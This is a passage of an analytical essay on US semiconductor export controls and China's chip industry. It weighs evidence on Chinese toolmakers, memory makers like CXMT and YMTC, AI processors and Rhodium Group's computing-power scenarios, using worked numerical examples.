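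Triolo goes further in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, arguing that the controls led to rapid domestic substitution and made the leading Chinese toolmakers competitive enough to challenge American companies outside China. Sales to foreign fabs, which are free to choose their suppliers, would be good evidence for this, but Chinese toolmakers must have made few in 2023. If China bought about a third of the world's chipmaking equipment that year, their 9.6% share of the Chinese market would account for all of the 3.2% global share that Allen calculated.

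Allen accepts that the controls made both the government and companies keener on local suppliers, but replies that this did not necessarily make them replace foreign tools faster. YMTC's new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers are awkward for his argument, because here a fab changed what it did as well as what it wanted. The partnerships are still only a first step, since they can fail to produce a usable machine.

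Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides specify which controls their counterfactuals remove. YMTC's campaign began before the October 2022 rules, so it would have happened without them, but it probably would not have happened without the ZTE ban and the other early measures. If Allen's first explanation is right, the early controls helped Chinese toolmakers by bringing them customers, while the 2022 rules may have hurt them on balance by taking away American parts and expertise.

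Together, the controls since 2018 very likely raised Chinese toolmakers' market share, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The controls added 20 percentage points by 2025 if the share would otherwise have stayed at 15%, or 10 points if state support and better tools would have raised it to 25% anyway. The end of stockpiling could account for some of the increase in either case.

### The September 2026 "chokepoints" report

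In September 2026 several news reports presented new evidence that American controls had helped China. One of them, TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, relied on a Morgan Stanley analysis, reported by the South China Morning Post, of 229 companies that listed between 2022 and 2026 on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies. Morgan Stanley classified the companies by whether they worked on technologies for which China depended on foreign suppliers.

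About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 worked on such a chokepoint, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Morgan Stanley identified 21 of these companies in 2026, and 19 had close ties to the chip supply chain. A broader group, companies that contributed to China's self-sufficiency, made up about 60% of those listing in 2026, up from 41% in 2022.

This analysis counts companies that are trying to solve a problem, whether or not they have succeeded. A company can list on the stock market before it has a competitive product. The analysis also has no comparison group, and its earliest listings date from 2022, four years after the ZTE ban, so it cannot show whether chokepoint companies were already becoming more common before the controls.

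Chokepoint companies' share of new listings can rise without more of them listing. If they made up eight of 100 new listings in one year and eight of 40 in another, their share would rise from 8% to 20%. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. If 21 companies were one in five of the 2026 listings, about 105 companies listed that year, which leaves only about 124 for the previous four years combined.

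Government policy also influences which companies can list. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (June 2026) reported that Beijing was trying to increase listings by chip and AI companies as part of its push for self-reliance. *Shanghai to launch ‘choke point’ tech funds, relax some pre-profit listing rules* (Nurmamat, July 2026) reported that the city would set up funds for chokepoint technologies and let AI and nuclear fusion companies list before they made a profit. If officials favour companies that replace imports, the mix of listings will shift towards them even if their technology isn't improving.

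The controls may well have encouraged that policy, and investment can help toolmakers grow. The Morgan Stanley figures are therefore reasonable evidence that China is directing more capital to chokepoints, but they do not support TechRadar's suggestion that China could now do without American hardware.

### From market share to better chips

Chinese toolmakers have gained most in equipment for older chips. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell put Chinese toolmakers' share of the domestic market at 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. Naura reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28nm production. These furnaces heat wafers to grow thin layers or change the silicon's properties. Buying them from Naura makes SMIC less dependent on foreign suppliers but does not bring it closer to making a 5nm chip.

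Allen found that in 2023 Chinese tools were still almost exclusively for mature nodes and far behind the best foreign ones, although industry sources told him they had become more competitive in older processes. Tools for mature nodes can still help at the frontier, because their sales pay for research on more advanced tools. Some machines also work at many nodes, so a toolmaker may be able to adapt a good 28nm etching machine for 14nm or 7nm.

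Buying tools from domestic suppliers also protects China against future restrictions. Suppose the United States and its allies stopped selling China any etching machines. Fabs that already bought 40% of their machines at home would lose 60% of their supply instead of all of it, and their domestic suppliers would have experience to build on. China's current lag doesn't reflect this benefit, because it would reduce only the delay caused by stricter controls, if they were imposed.

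Domestic lithography machines would matter more for the lag than any other domestic tool, but there is much less evidence of progress on them. The 2015 roadmap projected that Chinese companies would supply half of all 90nm lithography machines before 2020, but in 2026 the South Korean expert Ahn Jin-ho still knew of no one using an older Chinese machine in mass production. SMIC makes its most advanced chips with imported scanners. AEI estimates that China has several hundred DUV machines and expects Huawei to use the chips they print in its AI processors.

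Effort in lithography has clearly increased. The government runs an EUV project in Shenzhen, and Huawei filed a patent on EUV lithography in 2022. In October 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported, citing unnamed ASML employees, that a former colleague who had stolen trade secrets was working for Huawei. In January 2026 Zhejiang Province set a five-year target of designing and making domestic chips and equipment at nodes from 7nm to 3nm. The patent and the provincial target don't show that China has built a lithography machine that a fab can use.

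A Chinese immersion scanner would first have to pass trials on a production line, and passing at 28nm would not make it good enough for 7nm or 5nm. If a scanner aligned one exposure with the next to within 8nm, the error could be a tenth of an 80nm pitch but a quarter of the finest pitch in the Kirin 9030. Although such a scanner could not print the finest layers of an advanced chip, SMIC could use it for the coarser layers and keep its ASML machines for the critical ones. That would free some ASML capacity and let SMIC make more of these chips.

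## Why the gap can widen in some segments and narrow in others

Chinese toolmakers have gained most in equipment for older chips, and Chinese chipmakers are also stronger in older chips than in advanced ones. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell of CSIS estimate that China has about half the world's capacity for mature-node chips, roughly those at 28nm and older. But Downing reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026) that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume in late November 2026.

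The controls restricted some kinds of chip much more than others, so an analyst can treat the differences between segments as a rough experiment. If the gap widened most in the most restricted segments, that would suggest that the controls worked.

Three of the six segments in the table are types of memory. DRAM is a computer's working memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that feeds data quickly to an AI processor. NAND flash stores files in phones and solid-state drives. CXMT is China's largest DRAM maker, and YMTC is its largest NAND maker.

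| Segment | What China lost, and when | How the lag or share has moved | Likely effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | EUV machines (2019), TSMC's services for Huawei (2020), other advanced tools (2022) | Lag up from 3.25 years at 7nm to at least 5.5 years at 5nm | Wider lag, probably by 1.5 years or more |
| HBM | Advanced HBM and some packaging tools (December 2024) | From no Chinese HBM3E to limited production, at least two years after the leader | Less HBM for AI chips, but an earlier market for CXMT |
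| Ordinary DRAM | Tools for chips beyond set limits (2022) | CXMT's share of world revenue up from 5% to 9% in a year | Unclear |
| NAND flash | Tools for chips beyond set limits (2022), YMTC's Entity Listing (December 2022) | YMTC's share of world output up nearly 4 points in a year, to 16% | Unclear |
| Mature-node chips | Very little | China at about half of world capacity | Small, possibly some extra growth |
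| AI processors | TSMC's services for Huawei (2020), Nvidia's best chips (2022) | Wider performance gap, but domestic share up from under 10% to 41% | Wider performance gap and higher domestic share |

Logic and mature chips fit the expected pattern, but memory does not fit well. The memory maker YMTC has gained market share since the United States put it on the Entity List.

The controls also restricted Chinese companies less in practice than on paper. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. In logic chips, CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that American officials underestimated how well Chinese companies could work around technical thresholds, citing the 7nm phone chip that SMIC made for Huawei in 2023.

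### Banning a tool and banning a chip

Measuring the dose on a single scale hides the difference between bans on tools, which make it harder for a Chinese company to manufacture chips, and bans on finished chips, which make it easier for that company to find customers. SMIC faced tool bans but gained Huawei's orders when Huawei lost access to TSMC. Samsung and other foreign companies can still sell ordinary DRAM and NAND in China, so the controls give CXMT and YMTC much less protection from competition in those markets.

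HBM is the clearest case of a chip ban creating a market. Chinese companies could buy large amounts of foreign HBM until December 2024, when the United States first restricted sales to the whole country, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. In October 2026 CXMT was preparing to make HBM3E, an advanced type, although only 20–30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing Reuters, adds that CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, and would probably cost more than foreign products.

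A Chinese AI company that could buy SK Hynix's HBM3E would have little commercial reason to choose CXMT's. But Chinese AI chipmakers were short of memory, and the HBM they bought through unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price. CXMT therefore probably got customers earlier than it would have without the controls. Whether this will shorten CXMT's lag depends on how much it learns from those early orders, and on how much the restrictions on packaging tools hold it back.

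Even the current lag is uncertain. SK Hynix shipped HBM3E in volume in 2024. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the technology consultancy Futurum, puts CXMT "one cycle" behind because it was shipping equivalent chips in 2026, but Popa's report suggests that those chips were not yet equivalent. If CXMT's chip counts only as HBM3, the lag is longer because it runs from the date when SK Hynix first made HBM3. If the lag is measured by volume production, it would also still be growing.

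### SMIC, CXMT and YMTC

The three chipmakers need different things from their tools. SMIC has to print ever finer lines, the step where losing EUV hurts most. NAND makers increase capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, so YMTC depends more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography. Chinese toolmakers already sell many machines for those steps, and YMTC began replacing American technology early. Losing access to American tools therefore probably hurt YMTC less than it would have hurt SMIC.

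CXMT is somewhere in between. Its foreign rivals use EUV for some layers of their newest DRAM, but a fab can still make DRAM that sells well without using EUV. CXMT, founded in 2016, also began with help from abroad. SemiAnalysis attributes its growth to technology transfer, recruitment and long-term state investment. These advantages mostly predate the broad controls of 2022, so CXMT might well have gained ground without the controls.

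A shortage of ordinary DRAM is a rival explanation for CXMT's recent gains. CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 9% a year later, as 박 reported in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026). Over the same year, total DRAM revenue rose by 369%, mainly because demand from AI companies drove up prices. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* explains that the leading suppliers had shifted investment away from ordinary DRAM, which left it scarce.

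CXMT's share of ordinary DRAM can rise without any increase in its own output if its rivals switch production to HBM. For example, if CXMT makes 5% of the world's ordinary DRAM and its rivals move a fifth of their output to HBM, CXMT's share rises to about 6.2%. If ordinary DRAM also becomes more expensive relative to HBM, CXMT's share of total DRAM revenue rises too. That share would not change if all DRAM prices rose by the same percentage.

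Experts disagree about how long the gains will last. Some attribute the rise in CXMT's share price to a temporary shortage, while others see a lasting shift towards Chinese chipmakers (Ang, 2026, *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready*). CXMT's revenue share slipped from 10% in the second quarter of 2026 to 9% in the third, according to figures 박 takes from the research firm Counterpoint. Counterpoint thinks the share could fall further as rivals supply more HBM4, the next generation of HBM.

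CXMT and YMTC are both expanding. YMTC plans for DRAM to make up roughly half the output of its new Wuhan fab, due around 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Industry executives expect the new capacity to serve mainly Chinese customers, according to KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*. Keeping their market shares after the shortage ends and selling more abroad would be better evidence of a lasting gain than their sales during the boom.

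### Mature chips as the comparison group

Mature chips are the closest example of how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls, because Chinese fabs could buy almost any tool they needed to make them. CSIS finds that China's capacity for mature chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025. This suggests that state funding can build a very large industry even when its tools aren't banned, though the same funding may not have worked as well at 5nm, where fabs need much more than money and machines.

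The controls could also have affected mature chips indirectly. According to CSIS, some buyers turned to Chinese chips because they feared future restrictions. Investors who could not fund advanced fabs may have funded older ones instead. Comparing advanced chips with mature ones would then overestimate the harm from the controls, just as a study does if its comparison firms win orders that sanctioned firms lost.

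Half of the world's mature chip capacity doesn't guarantee half of the sales, because some fabs stand idle or have to cut prices if capacity grows much faster than demand.

### The strictest controls cover the hardest technologies

American officials aimed the controls at technologies that China would struggle to replace, so China might have fallen behind most in the heavily controlled segments even without them.

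Suppose that without controls China's lag would shrink by two years in an easy segment, stay the same in a moderately difficult one and grow by two years in a very difficult one. Officials leave the easy segment alone, partly restrict the moderate one and heavily restrict the difficult one. Even if the controls have no effect, the lag will grow most in the most restricted segment, and a simple comparison across segments will make the controls look very effective.

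SMIC's lag was not growing steadily before the tool bans took hold, and the extra patterning in its newest chips links its later delay directly to the missing EUV machines. The case that the controls had a real effect is therefore stronger for logic chips than it would be from the comparison between segments alone.

HBM has no similar record, because China had no HBM industry of its own before the controls. CXMT's other products are only a partial substitute. Wccftech reported a claimed yield of around 80% on CXMT's DDR5, a current type of ordinary DRAM. The much lower yield on HBM3E could reflect the controls, but HBM is also harder to make. If each layer in an eight-layer stack has an 85% chance of being good, only 27% of stacks work. If each layer has a 96% chance, about 72% of stacks work. CXMT could therefore be much closer to SK Hynix in yield per layer than in yield per stack.

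The bias can also make controls seem less effective than they were if officials restrict a company because it is catching up quickly. YMTC's share rose after its listing, but it might have risen more without the listing.

### A wider lag with a higher domestic share

Two measures of the gap in AI processors can give opposite results. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, calculates that Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. If performance doubles every 1.43 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's processors, a ratio of five to eight equals a lag of 3.3 to 4.3 years, and a ratio of 17 equals 5.8 years. The conversion is rough because Hudson may measure performance differently.

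Over roughly the same period, Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market rose from less than 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025, while Nvidia's fell from over 95% to under 60%, according to the newsletter Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. CSIS cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that the domestic share will reach 50% in 2026.

An example with invented numbers shows how the gap can widen in some segments and narrow in others. Over 4.3 years, the performance of the best foreign chip doubles three times, while that of the best Chinese chip doubles twice. During that time, the controls start to cap the performance of the chips that foreign companies may sell to China.

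| | Start | 4.3 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the best foreign chip | 4 | 32 |
| Performance of the best Chinese chip | 1 | 4 |
| China's lag | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Foreign chips sold in China | 900,000 with a performance of 4 | 400,000 with a performance of 8 |
| Chinese chips sold in China | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Chinese share of chips sold | 10% | 60% |
| Chinese share of computing power sold | 3% | 43% |

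Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market rises sixfold while their lag behind the leader grows by 1.4 years. They can win customers without matching the leader's best chip because those customers can't buy it. A critic of the controls could cite the market share and a supporter could cite the lag, and both would be accurate.

The actual share figures may also leave out smuggled chips. If smuggling made the market a quarter larger than the official count, a 41% domestic share would really be about 33%.

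Unit volumes also don't show how much computing power the chips provide. CSIS reports that Alibaba has delivered over 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E processors and that at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips. These figures are good evidence that China's AI chip industry is growing. But the Zhenwu is supposedly comparable to the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules, so each one adds much less computing power than Nvidia's best chip would.

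### Output, revenue and cost

YMTC's rank in the NAND market also depends on the measure. It entered the top three by output for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, when it passed Japan's Kioxia, according to China Economic Review's *China’s YMTC takes place among global top three flash-memory suppliers* (2026). In the third quarter it was still third by output, measured in bits of storage, but fifth by revenue, based on the market shares in Choi's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (2026).

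| Company | Share of bits shipped | Share of revenue | Revenue per bit, relative to the market average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 24% | 28% | 17% higher |
| SK Hynix | 21% | 19% | 10% lower |
| YMTC | 16% | 13% | 19% lower |

Samsung earned over 40% more per bit than YMTC. Choi attributes YMTC's low revenue mainly to its products, since it supplies less of the expensive storage that data centres use. SK Hynix also earned less per bit than the average, so a low price per bit does not prove that a company's technology is behind. Neither revenue share nor bit share directly measures the lag.

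Measuring the gap by cost can give yet another result. If CXMT and SK Hynix spent the same amount on each HBM3E chip they started, each working chip would cost CXMT 2.3 to 3.5 times as much, based on the companies' reported yields. CXMT could halve its lag in launch dates and still be unable to compete on price. Chinese makers of mature chips, by contrast, compete very well on price despite being several years behind.

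In *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, Miller (2025) considers China's chipmaking, the quality of its AI models and its share of the AI infrastructure market separately, rather than combining them into a single score. This makes the results harder to summarise, but it prevents progress on AI models from being counted as progress in manufacturing.

### What an average hides

Suppose China starts four years behind in both logic and memory. Under the controls, its lag in logic grows to six years and its lag in memory shrinks to two. With equal weights, the average is still four years, so an analyst who looks only at the average will conclude that nothing happened. If logic gets 70% of the weight, the average lag grows to 4.8 years. If memory gets 70%, it shrinks to 3.2 years.

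China's overall market share can fall even when its share of every segment rises. Suppose the world buys $80 billion of ordinary DRAM, of which China supplies 10%, and $20 billion of HBM, of which it supplies none. China's overall share is 8%. Sales of HBM then grow to $80 billion, and China's share rises to 12% in ordinary DRAM and 1% in HBM. Its overall share falls to 6.5% because the market has shifted towards HBM, where China is weaker. This is essentially why Counterpoint expects HBM4 to cut CXMT's share.

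Broader averages hide even more variation. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners in eight areas of technology, and finds China dominant in connected devices and critical raw materials, roughly level in AI models and far behind in semiconductors. CSIS estimates that Chinese chips met about 30% of domestic demand in 2025, far below a 70% target, but this figure combines segments in which China is strong with others in which it has barely started.

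Averaging the gaps in logic and memory is especially misleading when a product needs both. Futurum estimates that each Huawei Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that HBM supply limits production more than processor die supply does. If Huawei has enough dies for 800,000 processors but only four million HBM stacks, it can finish 500,000 processors. Better yields at SMIC would not raise that number until CXMT or another supplier provided more memory.

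Stockpiling delayed the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies reportedly bought seven million Samsung HBM chips in the month before the December 2024 controls took effect, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. If all of these were complete, suitable stacks, they would be enough for 875,000 processors with eight stacks each. Huawei's output in 2025 may therefore understate the effect of the HBM ban.

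### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, models how tighter controls on chips and computing power would change the gap. It measures the gap by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by the total available to Chinese companies. In the transactional scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the enforcement scenario, it restricts these rentals, cracks down on smuggling and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200.

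In 2027, the gap peaks at 7x under the transactional policy and doubles from 6x to 12x under robust enforcement. The 2030 results depend heavily on how quickly China increases its own chip production.

| US policy | Gap in 2030 with a weak Chinese ramp | Gap in 2030 with a strong Chinese ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5x | 3x |
| Robust enforcement | 17x | 5x |

Enforcement makes the 2030 gap 3.4 times as large if the Chinese ramp is weak under both policies, but only about 1.7 times as large if the ramp is strong under both. These comparisons assume that the policy doesn't change the ramp. Rhodium's published results combine each policy with both ramps but don't show whether enforcement makes a strong ramp more likely.

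That omission matters because critics of the controls argue that restrictions speed up Chinese production. If enforcement turned a weak production ramp into a strong one, the 2030 gap would be 5x under either the transactional policy or enforcement, so tightening would have no effect. If enforcement instead weakened the ramp, for example by cutting off smuggled HBM, the gap would be 3x under the transactional policy and 17x under enforcement.

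A gap of 3x means China has 33% as much computing power as the United States, 5x means 20%, and 17x means 6%. Suppose the response to enforcement is partial, and the chance of a strong ramp rises from 30% to 70%. China would then have, on average, about 24% as much computing power as the United States under the transactional policy and 16% under enforcement. Even a large substitution effect would not cancel out the denial effect by 2030.

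On Rhodium's figures, the two policies would give the same result only if enforcement raised China's chance of success from 0% to 100%. Tightening would backfire by 2030 only if it led China to increase production faster than in Rhodium's strong case. It could still backfire later if Chinese production kept growing.

Rhodium's gap measures computing power rather than manufacturing. The enforcement scenario restricts chips and rentals, which sends more customers to Huawei and SMIC, but adds no new bans on chipmaking tools. It could therefore widen the gap in computing power while narrowing SMIC's manufacturing lag.

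### Would American chips weaken demand for Chinese ones?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance, while selling it American chips would keep it dependent. Nvidia's share of over 95% in earlier years supports the claim about dependence, because it left Chinese designers few customers to learn from.

Beijing can prevent renewed sales of American chips from weakening demand for Chinese ones. Eye on China reports that Beijing told agents in January 2026 to block H200 imports, and CSIS reports that it was also planning to cap the number of advanced AI chips Chinese companies could import. If Chinese companies may buy American chips only when they have no alternative, those chips will replace few domestic ones. Rentals would be harder for Beijing to stop at the border, so the transactional scenario might weaken demand for Chinese chips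 more than H200 sales would.

The effect also depends on whether Chinese chipmakers can sell all the chips they make. Suppose Chinese AI companies want three million processors a year and domestic companies can make only one million. If China imported another million, Chinese chipmakers could still sell every chip. If domestic output grew to 2.5 million, the same imports would leave half a million Chinese chips unsold.

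In late 2026 the market looked more like the situation with one million domestic chips. Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies had raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% as memory became more expensive, and that Cambricon's sales fell short of expectations because chip supply had tightened. At that point, more American chips would probably have reduced Chinese chipmakers' sales only slightly, though they might have discouraged investment in future capacity.

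Experts told AFP (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs*, 2026) that tighter restrictions reduce China's access to chips in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop its own. But Beijing already had a strong incentive to do so, and money and orders alone can't quickly remove shortages of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced manufacturing capacity. The argument for selling American chips would be stronger if Chinese companies had plenty of chips to sell and were free to compete for customers.
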